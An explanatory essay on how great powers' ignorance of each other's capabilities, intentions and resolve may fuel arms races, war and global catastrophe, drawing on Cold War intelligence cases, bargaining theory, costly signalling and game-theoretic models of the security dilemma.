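# How Uncertainty About Rivals' Capabilities and Intentions Drives Great-Power Competition and Catastrophic Risk

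## What do rival powers not know about each other, and how could that lead to catastrophe?

Great powers, the few states with the strongest armed forces and economies, know far more about their own weapons, plans and limits than about their rivals'. Strategists and political scientists have long seen this ignorance as one cause of arms races, crises and wars. More recently, researchers who study threats to all of humanity have asked whether it also makes a global catastrophe more likely.

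In the 1970s Major General George Keegan, the head of US Air Force intelligence, concluded that a Soviet test site for nuclear rocket engines housed a particle-beam weapon meant to destroy American missiles. American satellites had photographed the site, south of Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan, which the CIA called Unidentified Research and Development Facility Three. The main building was 700 feet long, reportedly with concrete walls ten feet thick, and Soviet crews were making segments for steel spheres about 18 metres across and hollowing out chambers in the granite. Keegan took his case to the public after he retired in January 1977. According to *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992), a tour of the site in September 1992 revealed that the building serviced test reactors and the spheres were tanks for liquid hydrogen.

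At the time, President Carter, his defence secretary, the CIA and the acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency all denied Keegan's claim of a Soviet breakthrough. By Pike's account, the uproar still gave the Carter administration the political push to significantly expand its own beam and laser research, which later fed into the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme. Garthoff (2016), who had worked for the CIA during the Cold War, adds that Soviet beam weapons became a major concern of official US estimates in the 1970s and 1980s. This concern is compatible with the denials, because an analyst can be fairly sure that a rival has had no breakthrough and still not know what the building is for.

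### Ways of not knowing

Governments mostly want to know about a rival's capabilities, intentions and resolve. Capabilities are what a state can do with its forces, technology, industry and research. Intentions are what it plans or wants to do with them. Resolve is how much loss and risk it will accept rather than give way, such as whether it would go to war for an ally. Satellites reveal a great deal about capabilities, some things about intentions and hardly anything about resolve.

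Even when a state can see a rival's capability clearly, it may not know what the rival intends. In January 2025, Feast and Doyle's *Satellite images show China building huge secret fusion research facility, analysts say* reported on a site at Mianyang in south-western China. A US official had shown the site in 2020, when it was a cleared plot, among images of suspected nuclear weapons facilities. Analysts now believed it was a laser fusion centre, with an experiment bay about 50% larger than that of its American counterpart. Such a centre can be used to research clean energy or to study nuclear detonations without a test explosion. Decker Eveleth, one of the analysts, told Paddison, in *China is building a giant laser*, that the building might be a sign that China does not plan explosive tests, but that it might also help Chinese designers make smaller and more sophisticated warheads. Siegfried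 Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told Feast and Doyle that he was not much concerned, because China has only 45 past nuclear tests to compare such experiments with, against 1,054 for the United States.

Rivals can also be ignorant in different ways, and Garthoff's account of the Cold War contest to build a nuclear-powered aircraft includes examples of each.

An information asymmetry exists when one side knows something relevant that the other does not. The Soviet leadership, for example, knew that it had a nuclear aircraft programme and how the work was going. In November 1957, American estimators wrote that they had no positive evidence of such research but assumed it was probably under way. Moscow cancelled the programme in 1961, but the estimators did not write until mid-1963 that it might have been cut back or cancelled.

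Uncertainty can also be shared, meaning that neither side has the answer. At first, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union knew whether a reactor could power an aircraft without exposing the crew to too much radiation. The US Air Force carried a test reactor on bomber flights between 1955 and 1957 to test the shielding. Soviet engineers made similar flights in 1961 and concluded that the shielding problem was too great. Before these experiments, even a perfectly placed spy could not have settled the question.

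A misperception is a mistaken belief about a rival, and it can come from missing information or from misreading the information available. In December 1958 US Air Force intelligence held that a Soviet nuclear propulsion system might already be in flight tests. The Air Force was guessing because it lacked information, and more than two years passed before the Soviet Union flew an aircraft carrying a reactor, which did not power it. At Semipalatinsk, American analysts had plenty of information but misread it. Rings of sensors surrounded the site, and analysts at first thought they tracked clouds of hydrogen, which was close to the truth (they measured radiation from nuclear rocket tests). Some analysts then decided that the sensors were spaced too precisely for that and must be there to follow a beam. Pike finds no sign that anyone proposed nuclear rockets as an explanation, so more photographs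 might not have helped much. The United States had already ended its own nuclear rocket programme and saw no obvious use for one.

Doubts about a rival's immediate plans and doubts about its future strength can lead to different kinds of attack. A preemptive attack is a first strike by a state that believes an enemy attack is hours or days away, and the danger is that it has misjudged what the rival is about to do. A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects the rival to be stronger later. Keegan predicted that the Semipalatinsk facility would be fully operational by 1980. An American strike in 1978 to stop a beam weapon from ever working would have been preventive, while a Soviet strike because American bombers seemed to be preparing to take off would have been preemptive. Writers don't always make this distinction. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns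 of "pre-emptive war" in the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence, but by these definitions such a war would be preventive if the attacker's aim was to stop the rival from developing it.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that seriously harms humanity worldwide. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, include wars and plagues among their historical examples. Existential risk is narrower, covering only human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. *What is existential security* quotes *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes of the destruction of humanity's "longterm potential", whether through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes a 2022 American law that counts only extinction. A nuclear war between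 great powers that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential for Ord only if civilisation never recovered, and under the American law only if nobody survived.

A risk factor raises the chance of catastrophe from several sources without being a catastrophe itself. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* takes the term from Ord, who borrowed the approach from public health, where researchers ask how much ill health would disappear if people stopped smoking. Smoking contributes to cancer, heart disease and other illnesses, and hostility between great powers may similarly contribute to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and dangerous AI. Ignorance about rivals is a possible cause of that hostility, so the argument that it could lead to catastrophe holds only if ignorance increases hostility and hostility increases these risks.

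### The argument and its weak points

Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Great powers are poorly informed about each other.
2. This makes them arm, race or fight more than they otherwise would.
3. Such competition raises the chance of catastrophe, through war, accidents and the spread of dangerous technology.
4. The ignorance can be reduced at an acceptable price.

All of these points are open to dispute. The Semipalatinsk affair can support either side of the argument over how poorly informed great powers are. American agencies watched the site for years and never worked out what it was, but in 1977 several of them were right that no missile-killing beam was in prospect, which was what a president most needed to know. At Mianyang, outside analysts used satellite pictures and contract documents to reach a plausible identification of the building before it was finished, although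 Paddison found some experts who expected a different kind of fusion plant.

It is harder to establish that ignorance leads governments to arm, race or fight, because that is a claim about what they would have done with better information. In the case of the nuclear aircraft, accurate information fed the race. Soviet intelligence correctly identified an American flight in December 1955 as a successful test of reactor shielding, and the news stimulated a Soviet programme that had not been a priority. On the American side, Garthoff finds that changes in official estimates of the Soviet programme followed doubts about the American programme more closely than they followed the little that was known about the Soviet one. The Air Force, its contractors and their allies in Congress wanted the aircraft, and a Soviet competitor was useful to them. Pike similarly complains that worst-case assessments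 in general find supporters among people whose programmes stand to gain money and influence. If that is right, ignorance helped those lobbies, but they might have kept pushing for their programmes without it. Competition may also cause mistrust. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* lists paranoia about rivals' intentions among the things that competition produces.

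A more theoretical objection comes from Fearon's (1995) *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which starts from the fact that war is costly, so rational states should prefer some settlement to fighting. Fearon finds two main reasons they might not reach one. First, leaders have private information about their own capabilities and resolve, and they have incentives to misrepresent it to get a better deal. Second, states may face what he calls a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war, but at least one would have reason to break it later.

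A declining state may decide to fight a rising rival that has hidden nothing from it. Even if the two can count each other's missiles exactly, the declining state can see that in ten years its rival will be strong enough to dictate terms. The rising state promises restraint, but both governments know that nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. In most real cases, the declining state also doesn't know what its rival will want in ten years, but war doesn't require that uncertainty. The declining state may fight because it is certain, correctly, that its rival will exploit its strength.

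So the third premise can be true even if the second is false. Competition might be extremely dangerous but arise almost entirely from conflicting interests and promises that nobody can enforce. Better information about rivals would then leave most of the danger in place. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* partly supports this view, since it treats both of Fearon's mechanisms as sources of danger but gives more weight to commitment problems.

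### From competition to catastrophe

The division into war, accidents and the spread of technology follows Founders Pledge, which sorts seven more specific effects under those headings.

War is the most direct route from competition to catastrophe. Competition gives each side more destructive weapons and more occasions to fight. Brookings (2025) describes a return of great-power rivalry, with flash points that could plausibly escalate to all-out war, while AI and other advanced technologies add further dangers. A war between nuclear-armed states could itself be a global catastrophe.

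A technology could cause a catastrophe by accident, even if no state decides to attack. A government that fears coming second has a reason to use a technology before its engineers understand how it fails, and secrecy keeps out people who might have spotted the fault. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races to deploy risky technologies, stresses that such risks are shared, so the state that hurries does not bear all of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two rivals runs a 2% chance of causing a worldwide accident if it deploys at once, and 1% if it spends a year on testing first. The combined chance is about 4% if both hurry and about 2% if both test. A state that tests alone lowers it only to about 3%, and may lose the race. The temptation to hurry depends partly on how close the rival seems to be, so misjudging the gap could raise or lower the risk. A state that wrongly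 believes itself far ahead, for example, may take its time.

Dangerous technology also spreads. Founders Pledge argues that strategic competition has historically accelerated, and sometimes caused, the development of transformative technologies. Once a weapon or technique exists, other states can copy, buy or steal it, and terrorist groups may be able to as well. The worry is greatest for technologies that are easy to copy, such as software. Even if two rival governments are careful, their race could therefore give someone else the means to cause a catastrophe.

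Not every race comes close to catastrophe. The United States had spent about $7 billion on a nuclear aircraft by 1961, but both sides quietly cancelled their programs without producing a weapon. Founders Pledge expects competition to raise the risk on balance, but is unsure whether some of the effects raise or lower it.

### Reducing the ignorance

States often try to keep rivals from learning what they can do. Soviet managers at Semipalatinsk scheduled reactor tests for times when no American imaging satellite could see them. In November 1961, the Soviet defence minister and the head of military intelligence proposed spreading a "legend" that the nuclear aircraft, already abandoned, had flown successfully, although Garthoff found no indication that anyone carried out the plan. Openness is also risky, because an inspection that reassures a rival may also show it where to aim. Better information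 about each other does not help with what neither side knows, unless the two sides are willing to run experiments together.

### Where the argument comes from

These premises draw on three bodies of work. Cold War strategic thought contributed the concern with arms races and surprise attack, and the idea of the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe or more afraid. The study of war as failed bargaining goes back to Thomas Schelling in the 1950s and 1960s, and Fearon gave it its best-known form. It is partly a criticism of the earlier tradition. Fearon objects that fear alone does not explain why frightened states fail to strike a deal. Research on global catastrophic risk added the concern with extinction and irreversible collapse. Founders Pledge, which works in that field, starts from competition and asks what it leads to. The case that ignorance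 drives the competition in the first place rests mainly on the two older literatures, which deal mostly with wars and arms programmes that stopped well short of a global catastrophe.

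## Why can rivals not simply tell each other the truth?

Governments could remove much of this ignorance by answering each other's questions honestly, but they have reasons to lie because they want a better deal. A weak state that seems strong may deter an attack or win concessions. A strong state may hide its strength, because a rival that knew where it lay could prepare for it. An aggressive state gains by seeming peaceful, since neighbours that feel safe are slower to arm and seek allies. Rivals therefore have reason to doubt even an honest government, because a liar in its position would say the same things.

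Fearon finds these incentives at work in July 1914. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria-Hungary's plans to crush Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia, which turned out to be true. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg was hiding how strongly Germany backed Austria, for fear that Germany would look like the aggressor to the British public and to Social Democrats at home. To keep this hidden, he appeared to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference, and he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen any reason to give Germany the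 stronger warning it badly needed until 29 July, when Austria and Germany could no longer back down easily.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without losing anything, whether or not it is true. Fearon analyzes its effect when one state is deciding how much territory to seize from another. If the aggressor took less whenever its victim announced that it would fight, every victim would make that announcement, including those that wouldn't fight. The aggressor foresees this, so it ignores the announcement and takes as much as it would have anyway, leaving the risk of war unchanged.

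This result depends on how far the two sides' interests conflict. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) cites a proof by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that communication can be more precise when the parties' interests are closer. For example, two rivals that both fear an accidental war can probably believe each other's advance notice of a missile test. Fearon acknowledges that a government that expects repeated, similar disputes may also tell the truth to protect its reputation. But states have the most to gain from lying about the subjects that matter most in a crisis, such as what they would fight for and how well they would fight.

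A costly signal is an act that a state with other intentions or less strength would find too expensive to imitate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival does not know whether an island's owner values it at $10 billion or $2 billion, and will leave the island alone only if it believes the higher figure. The rival learns nothing from a press statement, because it is free and either kind of owner would issue one. A $4 billion garrison is worth building for an owner who would otherwise lose $10 billion, but not for one who would lose $2 billion, so a rival that sees the garrison learns that the owner values the island at $10 billion. It would learn nothing from a $1 billion garrison, because both kinds of owner would pay for that.

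The money for the garrison is a sunk cost, because the owner has spent it whatever happens next. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) contrasts sinking costs with tying hands, in which a leader makes a commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Fearon argued that President Clinton tied his hands in 1994, when the United States mobilised a large force to intervene in Haiti and calling it off would have done him serious political damage. A leader who means to carry out a threat expects never to suffer that damage, while a bluffer has to worry about it.

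It is dangerous for both leaders to tie their hands, because neither can then back down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though this makes war more likely. The model also implies that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Real leaders sometimes do, which Fearon treats as an unsolved puzzle for the theory.

Most real signals work in more than one way. Mobilising troops costs money, but it also improves the chance of winning and puts the leader's reputation at stake. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair. Instalment costs are fixed costs that a state will go on paying, such as the upkeep of American nuclear weapons in Europe. These weapons would be unlikely to change the outcome of a nuclear war, but paying to keep them there may help persuade a rival that the United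 States would defend its allies. Quek estimates that keeping about 20 of them at one base costs some $260 million a year. Reducible costs are paid now but partly recovered if the state carries out its threat. Hauling ammunition to a frontier might be an example, since the effort is wasted only if no war follows.

Quek tested all four types of costly signal in experiments. For sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility rose only when the cost was high. Reducible costs increased credibility even when they were low. The wider evidence on costly signals is mixed, as Quek says, and experiments are very different from real crises. But if the pattern holds between governments, many of diplomats' modest gestures are wasted.

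### Showing a weapon and hiding it

Proving to a rival that a weapon or a plan works can also ruin it. Early in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in Northeast Asia, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. By Fearon's account, the Japanese government was willing to compromise and might have shared this information if that would have brought Russia to terms. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have reduced its chances of winning. The Tsar, believing he held the stronger position, kept refusing real concessions, and Japan attacked.

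Some weapons are useless unless the rival knows about them. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically wipe out life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but it has not yet announced the machine when an American general orders an attack. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to introduce the term "clandestine capabilities" for forces that depend on secrecy to be effective. A state that reveals such a capability helps its rivals counter it. If the state keeps the capability secret, its rivals keep acting as though it did not exist.

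The political scientist Robert Axelrod, among others, thought that states should usually save their surprises for war. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long argue that a long peacetime rivalry gives states more reason to reveal some capabilities. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could replace it with another, and if the rival would have trouble countering it. For example, a navy may have learned to follow a rival's missile submarines by sound. If it has another way of finding them, or if the rival would need many years to build quieter boats, the navy can risk letting the rival know that its submarines are not safe. If the method is the only one and a new propeller would defeat it, the navy should keep it secret. Allison and Herzog (2020), in *Correspondence: Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, replied to Green and Long that revealing a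 capability could also spread the technology. Besides losing its advantage to a countermeasure, the revealing state could have a copy of its own technology used against it.

States also reveal weapons to make their rivals waste money. War on the Rocks, a defence website, counts the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft near the end of the Cold War as a successful American use of this approach. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state can provoke its competitors into paying for defences against a weapon they only partly understand. An accurate but incomplete disclosure can therefore mislead a rival, so unveiling a weapon does not always increase openness.

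These studies are mostly about long rivalries. Jensen, Atalan and colleagues (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, use a formal model to ask when a state should reveal a secret weapon in the middle of a crisis. They describe three scenarios:

- **Revealing to substitute for force.** A much stronger state shows a new weapon because its rival is behaving as though the balance were more even than it is. In a stand-off with the Philippines in the South China Sea, for instance, China might unveil a weapon instead of sending more ships.
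- **Revealing to reduce risk.** The two sides are about equally strong, but one is gambling, perhaps because its leaders feel that they are losing ground. If China surrounded Taiwan with ships and aircraft for such reasons, the United States might demonstrate an unknown technology rather than send carriers and bombers.
- **Revealing to compensate.** A state's forces have done badly in another war, and it wants others to stop marking down its strength. Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to show off new weapons for this reason, after old Western equipment had destroyed some of its newest formations in Ukraine.

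All three depend on the rival noticing the demonstration and drawing the intended conclusion. The report illustrates them mainly with hypothetical crises, so they are better read as hypotheses than as findings about what works. Jensen and colleagues warn that intelligence agencies tend to inflate threats, and that pressure to reveal a weapon could lead to escalation or give the rival time to counter it. The case of the gambling leader seems especially doubtful, because if he is taking risks out of fear of decline, a glimpse of a new enemy weapon might persuade him to act before the enemy has many of them.

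### France stops counting in public

On 2 March 2026, at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany, President Emmanuel Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in the number of French nuclear warheads and that France would no longer give figures for its arsenal. His stated reason for withholding the figures, in the *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), was "pour couper court à toute spéculation" (to cut short all speculation). *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (Chatham House, 2026) puts the arsenal before the increase at around 290 warheads and notes that France had emphasised transparency about the arsenal's size for decades.

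Macron's reason for withholding the warhead total is odd, since people usually speculate more about a number when it is secret. He may have meant that a published total would start arguments over whether it was enough and whom it was aimed at. *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, a CSIS commentary, interprets the missing figure as a shift towards strategic ambiguity. For about two decades French presidents had treated 300 warheads as the ceiling for a sufficient arsenal, and Macron no longer has to defend any particular number.

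Other parts of the speech fit this interpretation. Macron said that France's red lines are not legible and could not be. He also ruled out a rigid guarantee to European allies, partly because it would make France's adversaries less uncertain. But he spoke openly about what makes France frightening. He said that one French submarine carries as much destructive power as all the bombs that fell on Europe in the Second World War, and he announced the name of a new submarine due to sail in 2036. Potential attackers are supposed to know that France could do them unbearable damage, but not how many warheads it has or exactly what would make it use them.

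The French armed forces ministry disputes that the country has become secretive. Its brochure *La dissuasion nucléaire française* promises "adequate" transparency about doctrine, organisation and modernisation, and calls on the other recognised nuclear powers to be more open. In *Time for Strategic Clarity*, an interview published by the ministry, the armed forces minister Catherine Vautrin denies that France is entering an arms race, saying it does not base the size of its arsenal on other countries' forces. That may well be true, but it is cheap talk in the technical sense, because France would now issue the same denial whether the increase was small or large, and a Russian planner would have no official count to check it against.

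### What a rival intends

Foreign intelligence services can keep estimating how many warheads France has because the warheads physically exist, but they cannot photograph intentions. Intentions can also change, so an honest answer today would not bind whoever governs in ten years. And some states may have no plan to discover. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) distinguishes between expansionist states, which are determined to extend their power, status quo states, which want only to keep what they have, and opportunistic states, which would like more power but do not pursue it when that seems to require large sacrifices. The leaders of an opportunistic state may not know themselves what they would do if they had a chance to expand with little sacrifice, in which case they share their rivals' uncertainty.

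In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, and that competition will therefore remain the norm. His later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, examines cases that others regard as examples of trust, including Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906 and the superpowers between 1985 and 1990. He finds that even then the governments were acutely uncertain about each other and competed for security as a result. These cases are a good test because they are the most likely to contradict his thesis. But the governments also had conflicting interests, so finding uncertainty and competition together does not establish that one caused the other.

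The political scientists Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, with colleagues, answered Rosato in *Correspondence: Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Glaser and Kydd hold that restraint is informative when a state could have armed and chose not to. Any state can make a friendly speech, but a state that cuts its forces gives up some of the means an aggressor would need.

How much a government should infer from a rival's restraint depends on how often an aggressive state would show the same restraint. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government sees a 50% chance that its rival is aggressive. It thinks a peaceful state in the rival's position would decline to build a new missile force 60% of the time, and an aggressive one only 10% of the time. If the rival does not build the force, the chance that it is aggressive falls from 50% to about 14%. But if aggressive states would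 hold back half the time, because they are short of money or waiting for a better moment, the same restraint lowers the chance only to about 45%.

Rosato's pessimism makes most sense if aggressors can easily imitate restraint, and some kinds of restraint are surely easy to imitate. A state can put its missiles in storage and bring them out again next month. Destroying missiles that would take ten years to replace is much harder to fake, though rivals still learn nothing from it about what the next leader will want.

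The two camps also seem to disagree about how much confidence a state needs. A government might reasonably refuse to stake its survival on a rival that has a 14% chance of being aggressive, which is enough to support Rosato's claim that great powers cannot be sure of each other. Kydd and Glaser need only show that a 14% chance justifies steps that a 50% chance would not, such as a limited arms cut in return. The stronger version of Rosato's argument has trouble explaining the last years of the Cold War, because even if Washington and Moscow were as uncertain as he says, they agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles. States probably cannot be certain of each other's intentions, but they can still cooperate a good deal.

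All of this assumes that governments look at the evidence theorists think they should. Yarhi-Milo tested this assumption using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews with former officials. She studied American judgements of Soviet intentions under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term, and British judgements of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. According to one theory, which she associates with Kydd among others, officials should have watched for costly actions such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining a binding international organisation. According to another, associated with Glaser, they should have watched for changes in armaments.

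Both theories received only mixed support. The records fitted better with what Yarhi-Milo calls selective attention. Leaders gave great weight to vivid information, especially their own impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, although a leader with hostile intentions can easily be pleasant in conversation. Intelligence services relied on inventories of the adversary's weapons, which they spend much of their time compiling. In a *Princeton Alumni Weekly* interview about her later book on the subject, Yarhi-Milo adds that leaders often ignore their own experts' assessments. Under her theory, leaders who already distrust an adversary will also explain away even gestures that require a real sacrifice, for example as deception or as a sign of economic trouble.

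She did not ask whether the leaders or the intelligence services judged the adversary correctly, so her study does not show that meetings mislead leaders. She also studied only three cases, two of them American, which is a narrow base for a claim about governments in general. Still, her findings are a problem for anyone who hopes to reassure a rival with costly signals. If a government brings its troops home from a foreign war, the rival's president may care more about how that government's leader came across at the last summit, and the rival's intelligence service may care more about how many missiles the government still has.

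## How does doubt about intentions produce an arms race?

A government that cannot tell whether its neighbour is peaceful has to prepare for the possibility that it isn't, and the neighbour, seeing those preparations, then faces the same problem. In 1950 the German scholar John Herz named this the security dilemma. The British historian Herbert Butterfield described it at about the same time. Herz blamed the lack of any authority above states that could protect them, while Butterfield blamed fear and human sinfulness, and thought the dilemma was an underlying cause of all wars. Both believed that it could make enemies of states that meant each other no harm.

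*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the best-known account of how this happens. A state builds up its forces to protect itself, but most forces that can defend a country can also attack another, so its neighbour becomes less safe. The neighbour cannot see the state's intentions, and even if it could, the next government might have different ones, so the neighbour arms too. The first state assumes the neighbour knows its weapons are defensive, so it sees the neighbour's buildup as hostile and builds more.

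Jervis finds this mistake in a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Acheson and Senator Connally agreed that only a country planning aggression had anything to fear from the treaty. Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection to NATO was practically an admission that the Soviet Union planned aggression.

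Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, made a similar argument about Germany before the First World War. He told the king that if the German fleet became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, but no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers this half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British navy could already cut off German trade and seize German colonies in any quarrel, as the Germans knew.

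### Jervis's two conditions

Jervis argues that how severe the dilemma is at a given time depends largely on two conditions. One is whether governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Forts and fixed guns cannot be used to invade, so a state that relies on them makes itself safer without threatening anyone. If its neighbour buys mobile heavy artillery instead, the state has some warning of an attack. But many weapons serve both purposes. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover the battlefield. Even forts can help an aggressor, as Hitler's did by protecting Germany's western border while he put pressure on the countries to the east.

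The other condition is whether attack is easier than defence. This affects how much a state must spend to keep up with a rival. If it costs 50 cents to offset each dollar that a rival spends on attacking forces, an extra $100 million on one side leads to $50 million on the other, then perhaps $25 million in reply, and the race eventually stops. If it costs $1.50, the replies grow to $150 million, then $225 million. Ease of attack also matters in a crisis, because a frightened state has more reason to strike first if the side that does so is likely to win.

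Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments cannot tell offensive from defensive weapons** | The most dangerous world. Even satisfied states behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists but is milder. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
| **Governments can tell them apart** | Satisfied states can arm without alarming each other, but aggression may still pay. | The safest world. Aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy, and conquest is hard. |

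Leaders' beliefs about attack and defence can matter as much as the truth. Before 1914 European governments expected the next war to be short and thought whoever moved first would win it. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks Europe could have been in the safest world in the decade before the war if its leaders had understood the weapons they had. Better spying would probably not have helped them much, because the rival general staffs had the same misconception.

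Nuclear weapons make defence almost impossible, but Jervis argues that they can have the same calming effect as a strong defence if each side has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Submarine-launched missiles suit this purpose well. They are poor weapons for destroying submarines, so one country can build more of them without putting the other's at risk. Land-based missiles with several accurate warheads each are more dangerous because they can destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, which gives an advantage to whoever fires first. But Jervis admits that governments may still race to match each other's totals if they believe more missiles bring political advantages.

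Offensive realists, who think states seek as much power as they can get, doubt that these conditions explain much. They argue that attackers and defenders can use most of the same weapons, and that leaders in the same period often disagree about whether attack or defense has the advantage. The interwar disarmament conferences give them some support. Delegates tried at length to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones, but agreed on little beyond heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns.

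### One chance in seven

Jervis compares the dilemma to a stag hunt described by the philosopher Rousseau. A group of hunters will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers the stag but may still chase a rabbit for fear that someone else will.

An arms race can have the same structure. The invented numbers below show how well one state does, depending on what it and its rival choose.

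| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 0 | −8 |
| **State builds** | −1 | −2 |

The state does best if neither it nor its rival builds the weapons. If its rival holds back, the state prefers to hold back too, because the weapons cost more than the advantage is worth. But if its rival builds them and it doesn't, the result is a disaster for the state.

If *p* is the chance that the rival builds, the state can expect −8*p* if it holds back and −2*p* − 1(1 − *p*), or −1 − *p*, if it builds. The two are equal when *p* = 1/7, so the state does better to build if it thinks the chance is above about 14%. A government that is 80% sure its rival will hold back will therefore build, even though it would much rather that neither side did. A rival with the same preferences and doubts will build too.

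The threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to be caught unarmed. If the loss from holding back while the rival builds were 3 instead of 8, the state could hold back until the chance of the rival building passed one half. Jervis thinks the fear of being caught unarmed contributes most to the dilemma, and that states surrounded by oceans or with a margin of strength can safely be more trusting.

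The example also assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint. If the payoff for building alone changes from −1 to +1, the state does better by building, regardless of what its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to exploit the other. If both governments face those payoffs and choose only once, they will race even if they know everything about each other.

### How a small suspicion spreads

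If nearly all governments prefer mutual restraint, it is not obvious why any of them would put the chance of a rival building weapons as high as one in seven. Jervis thought part of the problem was that leaders do not understand the security dilemma. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that governments can end up in a race even if they understand the dilemma perfectly and reason without error.

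In their model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building but not its rival's, and this cost can include political costs as well as money. A few governments, the committed builders, have such low costs that they will build regardless of what the rival does. All the others would hold back if they were sure the rival would too.

A small suspicion can grow until every government builds. Suppose the loss from falling behind is still 8, but the gain from being ahead is only 0.35, and each government's cost of building is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 7. Committed builders, those with costs below 0.35, make up 5% of possible governments. A 5% chance of meeting one is enough to make a government build if its own cost is below about 0.73, so 10% of governments will build. Every government then faces a 10% chance of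 meeting a builder, which is enough to make those with costs up to 1.15, or 16%, build. The share keeps rising, to 23%, 30% and 38%, and after eleven rounds every government builds. These rounds are steps in the two governments' reasoning, which they go through before either orders any weapons.

The result requires several conditions:

- Each government's cost is private, and learning one government's cost reveals nothing about the other's.
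- Every government, even the one with the highest cost, would rather build than be the only one to hold back.
- There are enough governments at each level of cost to carry the fear to the next level. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. For any cost *c*, the share of governments with costs no higher than *c*, multiplied by the loss from falling behind, must be at least *c*.

The example meets the multiplier condition because the share of governments with costs up to *c* is *c*/7, and eight times that is always at least *c*. If 5% of governments are still committed builders but all the others have costs above 2, suspicion doesn't spread. The 5% risk would persuade only governments with costs below 0.73 to build, and none of the others have costs that low. They can safely hold back if they expect each other to do so. A race is still possible, but only if they all expect one.

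The amount of uncertainty therefore matters as well as the number of aggressive governments. If each side knows the other's costs to within a narrow range, mutual restraint can survive. Baliga and Sjöström also find that the fear cannot spread if one side's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that both governments know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. This suggests that successful spying would not be enough to stop the fear from spreading. The spying government might stop worrying, but its rival would not know this and would still have reason to fear it.

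### What talks can do in the model

Baliga and Sjöström then let each government send a message before it decides, either a friendly one, "Dove", or an aggressive one, "Hawk". Sending either message carries no penalty and commits the government to nothing. Every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, so all of them have a reason to say "Dove", which gives their rivals little reason to believe it. If the more aggressive governments simply said "Hawk" and the more peaceful ones "Dove", the race would go ahead as before.

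But a less obvious arrangement works. Governments with moderately low costs say "Hawk". They are nervous but not committed to building, and they most want to know what the rival will do. Everyone else says "Dove", including the peaceful majority and the most aggressive governments, which say it to pass as peaceful. If both sides say "Hawk", neither builds, because each has shown that it is not committed to building. If the messages differ, both build. If both say "Dove", the peaceful governments hold back and the aggressive ones build.

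This works because fear of the committed builders spread to everybody else through the nervous governments. Once the nervous governments have identified themselves, a peaceful government that hears "Dove" faces either another peaceful government or a committed builder. If committed builders are rare enough, the peaceful government can take the risk of not building, and the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

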